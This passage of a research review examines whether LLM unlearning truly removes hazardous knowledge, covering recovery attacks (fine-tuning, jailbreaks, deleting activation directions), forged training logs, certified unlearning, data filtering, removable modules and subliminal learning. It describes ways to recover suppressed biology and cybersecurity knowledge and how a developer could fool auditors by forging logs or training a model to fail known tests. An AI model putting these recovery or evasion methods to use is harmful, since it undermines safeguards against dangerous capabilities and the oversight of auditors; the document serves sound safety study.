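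Both results can be right. The earlier study scored the probabilities of the letters A to D, while Shone and Dunlap scored the full text of the answers. A model that can no longer connect the right answer to its letter would fail the first test and pass the second. TAR resisted the prompts in one study but showed signs of suppressing finished answers in the other, so resistance to prompts is weak evidence that a method has removed anything.

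### Did the experiments put the knowledge back?

Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that many recovery experiments prove less than their designers believe. Some add so much new information that they may teach the model again instead of revealing what it kept. Results also vary widely between tasks, so recovery on one test may not carry over to another.

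This objection applies to one of Shone and Dunlap's experiments, in which they returned a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons in several unlearned models to their state before unlearning. Some of the suppressed answers became the top-ranked answers again. But the restored state came from a model that could still produce those answers. If restoring a neuron means copying its old weights, then 40 neurons in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B contain about 490,000 weights. At 2 bits per weight, they could hold nearly a million bits, far more than is needed to store the answers. If it means copying the neuron's old activation on each question, then the original model contributes to each answer.

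The way models store facts makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Shone and Dunlap tried to remove 18 facts from a normal model, and for 15 of them they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons. If a single fact takes that many neurons, a few dozen probably can't hold the answers to hundreds of questions on their own, though they could still supply a missing part of each answer.

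Another of their experiments avoids most of the problem. Unlearning had shifted the models' activations on cybersecurity questions in one common direction. In models unlearned with K-FADE and CUT (RMU's original name), the researchers deleted that direction and changed nothing else. The right answer had ranked first on 32% to 47% of the questions before the deletion, and it ranked first on 72% to 84% afterward.

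Deleting a direction doesn't restore the old activations. Suppose the original model's residual stream is (3, 4) at some point and unlearning adds 20 to the second number, giving (3, 24). Deleting the second direction removes the original 4 along with the added 20, leaving (3, 0). If the later layers now produce the right answer, they must be using the 3 and their own weights, both of which the unlearned model already had.

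The result is strong evidence that most of these facts were still in the unlearned weights. A direction in this model is a list of 4,096 numbers, so the choice of direction could in principle add information. But this direction is an overall shift shared by many questions, and the researchers apply the same deletion to all of them. There is no obvious way for that deletion to supply the answers to individual questions, such as C for question 12 and A for question 13.

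Two smaller studies found similar results. In 2024, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* found that removing RMU's noise from the residual stream made the model coherent again and restored much, but not all, of its hazardous knowledge. The rest may have been lost, or some noise may have remained. *Red teaming LLM unlearning* examined LUNAR, a method that redirects a model's activations when it is asked a forbidden question. The difference between the original and unlearned weights had a rank of almost one. Deleting its main direction from the output of the changed layer restored every answer on a set of invented facts. The attacker used the original weights to find that direction but did not put any of them back into the model.

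### Counting what an attack adds

An experimenter can also limit how much information an attack could have added. A complete answer key for WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions takes 2 bits per question, or 3,974 bits. An attack that only raises the score to a given level needs less. If a model would otherwise guess among four options, information theory gives the minimum number of bits per question needed for an accuracy of p as

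2 − H(p) − (1 − p) × log₂ 3,

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). At p = 0.25 the result is zero, because guessing is free. At p = 0.78 it is about 0.89, or some 1,770 bits for the whole test. If an attack adds less than that and the model still reaches 78%, at least some of the knowledge must have come from the model.

Donoway and others (2025) measured how few weights an attacker has to train to bring out an ability that a model already has. They tested ordinary pretrained models that did poorly on a task, not models that had gone through unlearning. They chose weights at random and trained only those. Training between 10 and 100 weights closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands or tens of thousands of weights.

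A hundred 16-bit weights hold 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, and choosing at random which weights to train adds no information about the task. If training 100 weights brought an unlearned model to 78% on the cybersecurity test, those weights couldn't have held enough information to teach the model from scratch. Donoway and others suggest that the number of weights needed could help distinguish bringing out an ability from teaching it.

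The limit can't settle the question when an attack needs to change many weights. For example, 50,000 weights could hold 800,000 bits, which is plenty to store the test answers. The model may have learned the answers from the attack, or it may have already known them and needed a complicated change to express them. To find out which, an auditor would have to use facts like those in Deeb and Roger's experiment, where the training data can't contain the answers however large it is.

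### Near-perfect forgetting scores and high leakage

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft compared a standard measure of forgetting with the results of attacks. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TOFU's 200 invented authors, then used four methods to make it forget two of them. One method, AltPO, discourages the true answers and rewards plausible alternatives.

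The standard measure, Forget Quality, compares an unlearned model with one trained only on the other authors. A score near 1 means a statistical test found no clear difference between them. For the attacks, a second language model wrote eight kinds of adversarial prompts and revised those that failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

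| Method | Forget Quality | Replies counted as leaks |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

Part of this contrast arises because Forget Quality is a p-value. A high score means that the test failed to detect a difference, and with only 40 questions it could miss a large one. On the forget sets with 200 and 400 questions, RMU's score fell to 0.466 and 0.581. Most of the attacks that worked were simple. A direct request to answer the question from the training data produced leaks in 77.5% to 82.5% of cases, and multiple-choice prompts did so in 45% to 70%.

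The leak rates are harder to interpret, because Gupta and colleagues don't report one for a model that was never taught the facts. Such a model can invent plausible answers about an author it has never heard of, and the judge sometimes counts inventions as leaks. The judge gave 0.739 to a reply that said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when the correct answer was a florist and a game developer. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and found that the judge had classified seven correctly. The judge had counted seven of the ten as leaks, but two of those contained nothing true about the question. The sample was small and not random, so it can't be used to correct the rates in the table.

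Gupta and colleagues also compared the judge's scores with a measure of how many words a reply shares with the true answer, and found a correlation of 0.924 over 1,280 replies. This is limited evidence that the judge is reliable, because false answers can share most of their words with true ones. For example, the sentence about the architect and the journalist has 11 of the true answer's 14 words, in the same order.

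If a model that was never taught the facts scored 10% on this test, the four methods would have removed very little. If it scored 70%, NPO, SimNPO and AltPO would have removed most of the knowledge, and RMU less than a fifth. Its true score is unlikely to be that high, because some replies are too specific to be guesses. One NPO model repeated word for word a long sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his writing. That proves this fact survived, but we can't tell from the study how many others did.

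Translating the questions produced far fewer leaks. Across seven languages, only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) crossed the threshold, and German had the highest rate, at 10%. This test measured leaks by word overlap and used no adversarial prompts, so the figure isn't comparable with those in the table. Still, all four methods would have looked nearly perfect to an auditor who used only the translated questions, which shows how much an auditor's conclusion can depend on the test.

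### Methods that resist better

Most unlearning methods suppress the forbidden answers but leave the calculation that produces them largely intact. Several newer methods try to damage that calculation. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) starts from the idea that much of the change made by ordinary unlearning is wasted on general features, such as those that represent grammar or medical language. Any later fine-tuning quickly repairs those features, and the knowledge returns with them. CIR therefore identifies the directions common to many texts and removes them before calculating each update, so that the change falls on what is specific to the forbidden facts.

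The researchers tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with the same kind of attack as Deeb and Roger, in which the retraining facts differ from the test facts. On biology questions, CIR lowered accuracy after the attack 80 times as much as the best earlier method they tried, and on cybersecurity questions 30 times as much. It raised the model's loss on ordinary text by only 0.1%. These ratios, however, depend heavily on how badly the earlier method did. If that method lowered accuracy after the attack by a quarter of a point, CIR would lower it by 20 points, and a model that started at 60% would still score 40%, well above chance.

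Even a change aimed at the right neurons may not last. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* cites work by Lo and others (2024), who deleted the neurons behind particular concepts and found that the models quickly relearned those concepts using other neurons with similar meanings.

Lee and others (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested what would happen if unlearning perfectly achieved its goal for a model's outputs. They took a model with the forbidden capability and trained it to imitate one that had never been taught it. The first model's answers came to match the second's, but a little fine-tuning brought the capability back. The two-weight networks described earlier showed the same effect on a small scale, since they gave the same output but relearned at different speeds.

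They had more success when the imitator started from random weights, because it then had no old capability to keep. Training a new model from random weights takes a lot of computation, so they also tried unlearning a model, adding random noise to its weights, and training the noisy copy to imitate the unlearned model. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but takes more training to repair. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest version resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much computation. The method also made unlearning more robust on WMDP.

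Fine-tuning is auditors' best test, so models that resist it are harder to audit. A method like TAR is designed to make every fine-tuning attack fail, whether or not the knowledge is still there. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* acknowledges that effective resistance to fine-tuning would make the held-out-facts test much harder to apply. An auditor would then need attacks that don't rely on fine-tuning, such as deleting a direction or rounding the weights.

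### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack can show that knowledge survived, but the result of a failed attack applies only to that attack on that model, with the data and computation used. Suppose an auditor tries 20 attacks and the best one raises a model's score from 25% to 27%. Apart from sampling error, the best possible attack would raise the score to at least 27%, but the auditor can't tell from these results how much higher it might go.

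*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tested whether models that had unlearned biology were only refusing to answer. In many models, refusals depend on one direction in the activations, and deleting it makes the model answer. Only one of the six unlearning methods had produced a model with a clean direction of this kind. Deleting it reduced the refusal rate from 98% to zero, but the score on WMDP's biology questions rose by at most 1.4 points, so refusal wasn't what had kept the score low. The knowledge could still have been hidden in some other way, and for the other five methods the test couldn't show whether the models were only refusing.

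An attack's failure to recover knowledge is stronger evidence that the knowledge is gone if the same attack has worked on a model known to contain hidden knowledge, as in Deeb and Roger's experiment with separate layers. Without this check, an auditor can't tell whether the attack failed because the knowledge is gone or because the attack doesn't work, perhaps due to a badly chosen learning rate.

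Conclusions drawn from failed attacks can also go out of date quickly. When Li and colleagues introduced the unlearning method RMU in 2024, they reported that it withstood the GCG jailbreak attack and attempts to extract the knowledge with probes. Later that year, Łucki and others showed that jailbreaks that had seemed useless against unlearned models could work when applied carefully, and developed new attacks that recovered most of the supposedly unlearned capabilities.

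Shankar and colleagues found that no standard benchmark tests unlearned models against an attacker who has the weights and adapts to the method the developer used. TOFU and WMDP both use a fixed set of questions. A certificate based on attacks would therefore have to list the attacks, the data and computation allowed for each, and the best score any of them reached. The model would have to be retested whenever someone published a better attack.

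## Guarantees that rest on how the weights were made

Attacks can only test a finished model, but a developer can also offer evidence about how it was made, such as a record showing that no text on the forbidden subject went into training. This evidence has to come from outside the weights, because different training histories can produce the same weights.

### One set of weights, two histories

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and its loss on a training number x is ½(w − x)². The gradient for a batch is w minus the batch's average. If w starts at 0 and the step size is 0.5, a batch of 2 and 6 moves w to 2, and so does a batch of 3 and 5. If the 6 was forbidden, a developer could train on 2 and 6 but hand over a record listing 3 and 5, and anyone who repeated the calculation from that record would also get 2.

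Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, called this forging and studied it in neural networks. In their setting, the developer keeps a training log with saved copies of the weights (checkpoints), the batch for each step, and settings such as the step size. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next step with the listed batch, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Chips can add the same numbers in different orders and round them differently, so the verifier usually has to accept a small error. A developer who should have removed an example can exploit this by replacing every batch that contains it with one that has nearly the same gradient. The log then passes the check without listing the example, even though the model hasn't changed.

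Thudi and colleagues forged training steps for a small network that reads handwritten digits. For each step, they drew random batches from the rest of the data and kept the one whose result was closest to the real checkpoint. With 1,000 images per batch, the error was about 10⁻⁶. Smaller batches gave much larger errors, because a batch's gradient is an average over its examples, and averages over fewer examples vary more. They also proved that if two datasets come from the same source, the probability that one can forge the other approaches 1 as the batches grow.

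Researchers have concluded that unlearning is a property of the procedure that produced the weights, and that an outsider has to check that the developer followed that procedure. Neither the weights nor a log of the procedure is enough for this check.

The proof suits privacy requests better than the removal of dangerous knowledge. One person's record may well resemble millions of others, but virology papers don't come from the same source as the rest of a training set. Replacing all of them with text on other subjects while keeping every gradient nearly the same would probably be much harder than replacing one person's record.

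A model whose weights contain a recipe for a pathogen is no safer if training without the recipe could have produced the same weights. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) treats this possibility, called forging, as a flaw in any definition of unlearning based on which data a model saw, and argues that developers should focus on what the deployed model produces. That is reasonable for a model behind an API, but not for one whose weights are public.

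### How hard it is to forge a log

Forging works only if the verifier accepts the error it leaves. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) found conditions under which no other set of examples can produce exactly the same training step. A verifier can check these conditions quickly on a real checkpoint, and they held at every checkpoint the researchers sampled, including some that earlier work had considered forgeable because it allowed a small error. Baluta and colleagues showed that such errors grow during training until the final models are clearly different.

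Demanding zero error is practical only if the verifier has the same model of chip that was used for training. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) repeated the training steps of four small networks, the largest with 5.7 million weights. On the same model of chip, with the software set to do every sum in a fixed order, the error was exactly zero. On a different chip, it reached about 10⁻⁶ for the digit-reading network. Without the fixed order, the usual error on a single chip was 10⁻⁸, and a verifier using that as its threshold would have rejected an honest log from a different chip.

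When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors from forging were at least 10,000 times larger than these harmless errors in the 32-bit format and in one 16-bit format, and about 100 times larger in bfloat16, the less precise format common in training large models. When the forger had to replace only one example in a batch of 100 in bfloat16, some of the forging errors were no larger than the harmless ones. An informed verifier would therefore catch most current forgeries, but a developer hiding a few examples in large, low-precision batches might succeed.

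Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare suitable replacements are. For a broad class of models, the share of possible data points whose gradient matches a given one to within ε shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2). Here d is how many numbers describe a data point, and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If ε is 0.01 and d − r is 10, the factor is 10⁻¹⁰. Dixit and colleagues argue that a forger would therefore need strange-looking data, which statistical tests could detect. But Thudi and colleagues forged their batches from ordinary training images, which such tests would have missed. The error when the step is repeated is a better sign of forgery.

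### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning gives a mathematical limit on how much difference the deleted data can still make. Let U be the weights after unlearning and R the weights from training on the retained data alone. Both are random, because training is. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set of weights E,

P(U is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(R is in E) + δ.

Suppose E is the set of weights that pass a test on pathogens, and 1% of retrained models would pass it. With δ at 0.00001, the limit on the share of unlearned models that would pass depends on ε as follows.

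| ε | Largest possible share of unlearned models that pass |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20.1% |
| 5 | No limit, since the formula gives more than 100% |

The inequality holds for every E, which makes it much stronger than an inspection. E could be the set of all weights that reveal the knowledge when given a secret password, or all those that relearn it from a million tokens. The guarantee therefore covers attacks not yet invented, and the auditor doesn't have to understand how the model works. However, the guarantee is only relative to a retrained model. If retrained models can relearn the subject with little training, unlearned models may too.

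The mathematics is simplest when the loss is strongly convex, which means that it is shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point and a curvature of at least λ everywhere. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) gives a method for this case. The developer trains the old model on the retained data until the length of the gradient is at most Δ. The weights are then within Δ/λ of the lowest point, no matter where they started. The developer hides the remaining difference by adding random noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of

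σ = 2Δ√(ln(1/δ)) / (λε).

If Δ is 0.001, λ is 0.1, ε is 1 and δ is 0.00001, the weights are within 0.01 of the lowest point and the noise is about 0.068. An outsider can check this by computing one gradient for each retained record, which takes roughly one pass through the data.

A neural network's loss has many valleys, and the one where training ends can depend on where it started. A few more training steps on the retained data may therefore leave the old model in a valley it reached only because of the deleted data. According to *SoK* (2026), an overview of unlearning research, recent methods extend certification to neural networks by adding noise during fine-tuning or by using the curvature of the loss to estimate how retraining would have changed the weights.

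Dolgova and Stich (2026) report in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* that existing methods based on noisy fine-tuning severely reduce accuracy. They divide the weights' possible directions of change into separate blocks and add noise to one block at a time, which gives the same ε and δ with less damage at each step. This prevented the accuracy collapse in image classifiers, but that is still far from certifying a language model with billions of weights.

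Another approach is to train the original model with differential privacy, which limits the influence of each example and adds noise throughout training. Shankar and colleagues note that this gives unlearning a formal basis, which purely gradient-based methods lack, but makes language models less useful, particularly those trained on large and varied text. The basic guarantee also covers only one example, and ε grows in proportion to the number of examples removed. An ε of 0.1 for one document becomes 100 for 1,000 documents. The guarantee then allows the probability of an outcome to differ by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³, so it is meaningless for a whole subject.

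Even a perfect certificate would cover only the influence of the data on the list. Suppose a developer lists 10,000 virology papers and removes every effect they had on the weights. If the model also trained on an unlisted textbook that teaches the same methods, it can still have the capability even though the certificate is correct.

### What the training data cannot teach

A more direct guarantee is available if no training data contained the knowledge. Let Y be an unknown fact, such as which of four reagents a procedure needs. Let D be everything that goes into training, including the text, the code and any choices the developer makes along the way. Training turns D and some random numbers, which have nothing to do with Y, into the weights W. The data-processing inequality then gives

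I(W; Y) ≤ I(D; Y),

where I is mutual information, the measure that Deeb and Roger used to define removal. Processing can lose information about Y but can't create it. If D carries none, then no prompt or probe can identify the right reagent more than 25% of the time, unless the attacker supplies information about it.

Like the capacity argument, this rules out every way of storing the fact, but it works for a single fact as well as for a gigabyte of records. Even if the data leak 0.1 bits of information about the answer to each four-option question, the formula in the previous section limits accuracy to about 42%. But D must include indirect sources of information. A developer who trains 1,024 models and releases the one that scores best on a dangerous test can add up to 10 bits through that choice.

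Data can carry information about a fact without mentioning it. For example, chemistry papers may make it possible to identify the right reagent without ever naming it. The inequality gives no protection for a mathematical method, because the answer could not have been different and a capable model may work it out. Models did this with some of the algorithms that researchers had made them unlearn. The inequality also doesn't cover facts that a user puts in the prompt.

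Filters make mistakes too. In an Anthropic study, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch without it. Accuracy above random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, which left much of the capability in place. On a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%, a drop from 55% to 45% would be a reduction of that size, for example.

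### Filtering a language model

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering of pretraining data on language models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 550 billion tokens. Another model listed key terms from the 24,453 biology papers in WMDP's forget set. The stronger filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A weaker filter sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which let harmless ones back in. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training and caused no measurable loss of unrelated abilities.

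When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the options side by side, they scored at chance on WMDP's biology questions. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, while safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid Circuit Breaking, which scrambles a trained model's activations when a forbidden subject comes up.

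This is much more resistance than Glarou and Jaggi found in their filtered models, which caught up after 100,000 tokens. But those models only had to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, while O'Brien and colleagues' models had to answer specialist questions. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* also suited its test unusually well, since its key terms came from material published with WMDP. It might miss more of a dangerous subject that has no ready-made collection of papers.

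The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Adding Circuit Breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put such information in the prompt.

Resistance to fine-tuning on 300 million tokens also costs little to overcome. That many tokens is about 0.06% of the models' original training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 in rented computing time if the attacker already has suitable text.

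### Filtering protein models

In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), Maiwald and colleagues, many of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied data filtering in protein models. These models learn to fill in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and scientists use them to predict the effects of mutations. According to the paper, developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing a model's weights.

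The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights on about 315 billion tokens each. Some models were trained on all the proteins, and others on data with some or all of the viral proteins filtered out. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size, since the correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest without filtering, but by only 0.071 with it.

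Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance at every model size. The table shows the compute needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting viral proteins, in exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). The dollar figures for the two smaller models are based on these operation counts and the researchers' assumptions about hardware and prices.

| Weights in the model | Computation needed | Approximate cost |
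|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. If it grew in proportion to size, a model with 300 billion weights would cost up to about $8,000 to restore, which might stop a casual user but not an organised group. They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and the range for the 3-billion-weight model is wide because they scored it at only four points.

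These models were never taught the subject, so their relative relearning cost, R, is about 1. That is little evidence of safety when teaching the subject for the first time costs less than $80. This figure leaves out finding the data, which is easy for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. For secret or scattered knowledge, collecting the data might be the main obstacle.

The study also shows that allowed data can carry information about a forbidden subject. The researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral measurements, the same training closed 33% of the gap. An unfiltered model given the same training still did better, so the filter still had some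 effect.

A similar problem may affect Evo 2, an open DNA model trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Scale, an AI company, and several research partners report that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it. This knowledge could have come from related sequences the filter allowed, from sequences it missed, or partly from the recovery method itself.

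### Removable modules

Filtering produces one model with one set of capabilities, so a vetted laboratory that needs the missing knowledge would need a second model, trained separately. A developer can avoid full retraining by training in parts. Xue and colleagues describe SISA, which splits the data into separate groups (shards), trains a smaller model on each, and combines their answers. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 equal shards, that takes about a twentieth of the computation that full retraining would. But text on virology would probably be in every shard unless the developer had put the whole subject in one.

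Gradient routing does something similar inside a single network by controlling which weights each piece of text can change. In selective gradient masking (SGTM), which Shilov and others published in 2025, text on the forbidden subject changes only a reserved set of weights, which the developer deletes after training. The researchers used SGTM to remove one language from a model trained on two, and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia model needed seven times as many fine-tuning steps to relearn biology as a model unlearned with RMU.

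The main aim was to cope with labelling mistakes. When some forbidden text was mislabelled, SGTM balanced forgetting and general ability better than filtering did. This is probably because the reserved weights have already learned to predict such text, so learning it again in the rest of the network reduces the training loss less.

GRAM, from July 2026, applies the same idea to several subjects at once. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the design, which AE Studio developed with Anthropic. Every layer gets extra neurons, divided into one module per subject. When the model trains on virology text, it can use everything it has already learned to predict the text, but training updates only the virology module. Deleting that module afterwards removes most of what the model learned from the virology text. Since each module can be kept or deleted, one training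 run with four modules gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

The researchers tested GRAM in three settings:

- a small model of children's stories, which could forget any chosen topic and then performed almost the same as a model trained without that topic
- a larger model trained on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language
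- models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights

In the second setting, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the data, and the reduced model was about as resistant to retraining on small amounts of harmful data as a model trained on filtered data. An unlearning method applied after training was easy to reverse. GRAM matched filtering at every model size, and bypassing it took relatively more resources as the models grew. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out a dangerous task. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in its production models.

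The data-processing argument doesn't fully apply to a model like this, because the forbidden text was used in training. A virology paper mislabelled as general text updates the general weights directly. If the module is also active while the model trains on ordinary text, its output affects how the general weights change. Anthropic adds that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for either GRAM or filtering to separate them.

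GRAM could still help auditors measure how often their methods fail, because one run could supply several approximate pairs of models with and without a capability.

### Distillation into a fresh network

Distillation trains one model, the student, to copy the outputs of another, the teacher. Lee and others found that hidden knowledge survives distillation if the student starts from weights that already contain it, but not if the student starts from random weights.

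The data-processing inequality helps explain the difference. A student trained from scratch can learn about a fact only from its training texts and the teacher's outputs on them. Suppose the teacher outputs a recipe only after a secret password. If none of the texts contain the password, the teacher's outputs never include the recipe, and the student can't copy the weights that store it.

But outputs can carry traces that no reader would notice. For every token, a teacher with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens supplies 99,999 independent probabilities, and all its weights can affect them. In 2025, Cloud and others showed that models can pick up traits through such traces, and called this subliminal learning. They made a teacher favour owls, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal in more than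 60% of its answers, up from 12%.

A capability can pass between models in the same way. In another of their experiments, the teacher was a small network that could recognize handwritten digits and had a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student learned to match only those extra outputs, on images of random noise. It then correctly recognized more than half of a set of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing, although it had never trained on a real digit.

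Both effects depended on a shared starting point. When the digit-reading student started from different random weights, it learned almost nothing about digits, and the owl preference usually didn't pass between different base models. Cloud and others proved that if the student and teacher start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher's behaviour, as measured by the teacher's training goal. This holds whatever the inputs are.

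This supports distilling into a fresh network, but it doesn't prove that nothing gets through. The traces are still in the outputs, and a different training method might let the student learn them. The same evidence is a reason for caution about the method Lee and others tried that uses less compute, because a student that starts as a noisy copy of the old model keeps part of the old model's starting point.

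### Checking the developer's account

All these guarantees depend on what the developer did, so an outsider needs a way to check it. The developer can publish a hash of the training data, its order and the code before training starts, which would expose any later substitution. A verifier can then rerun steps from the training log, taking the precautions about chips and rounding that Suliman and colleagues described.

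Repeating every training step would take as much computation as the original training. Checking a random sample takes less but can easily miss a small deception. If a developer falsified ten steps in a long run, a verifier would have to repeat about 26% of the steps to have a 95% chance of including at least one falsified step. Saving checkpoints also takes a lot of storage. A checkpoint of an eight-billion-weight model takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so saving one at each of 100,000 steps would take 1.6 petabytes. With fewer checkpoints, the verifier has to repeat longer stretches, which gives rounding errors more time to grow.

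The verifier also has to see the data and the weights, which companies are reluctant to share. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting a developer prove that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies such proofs to unlearning and includes defences against a developer who replaces a forbidden batch with one that has a similar gradient.

These proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. Abbaszadeh and others (2024) built a system that proves the training of an image classifier with 10 million weights. Checking the proof took 130 milliseconds, but producing it took 15 minutes for each training step, with only 16 images per batch. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take 104 days, and large language models have hundreds or thousands of times as many weights.

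A valid proof can also be misleading if the developer knows in advance what it will cover. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined nine earlier schemes for proving properties of hidden models. Most either didn't specify when the developer learns the test data or assumed that the model or its training data were trustworthy. A dishonest developer who sees the test questions first could train a model to fail them while keeping the rest of its knowledge. The developer therefore has to commit to the model or its training data before the auditor reveals the test. Even then, the proof applies only to the questions in the test.

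Proving that a developer trained on a particular dataset also doesn't show that the dataset is free of dangerous material. Text is much easier to search than weights, but there is a lot of it. If an auditor reads 3,000 random documents from a filtered set of 300 million and finds nothing dangerous, the same arithmetic as for random prompts still allows for almost 300,000 dangerous ones. A targeted search would find more of the obvious ones, but if it relied on the same key terms as the filter, it would miss some of the same documents.

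Zhou and colleagues point out that replaying logs, certified unlearning and cryptographic proofs depend on particular training procedures, saved records or other preparations. A developer who trained a model without them can't add them later, so for most existing models an auditor has only the weights and whatever the developer kept.
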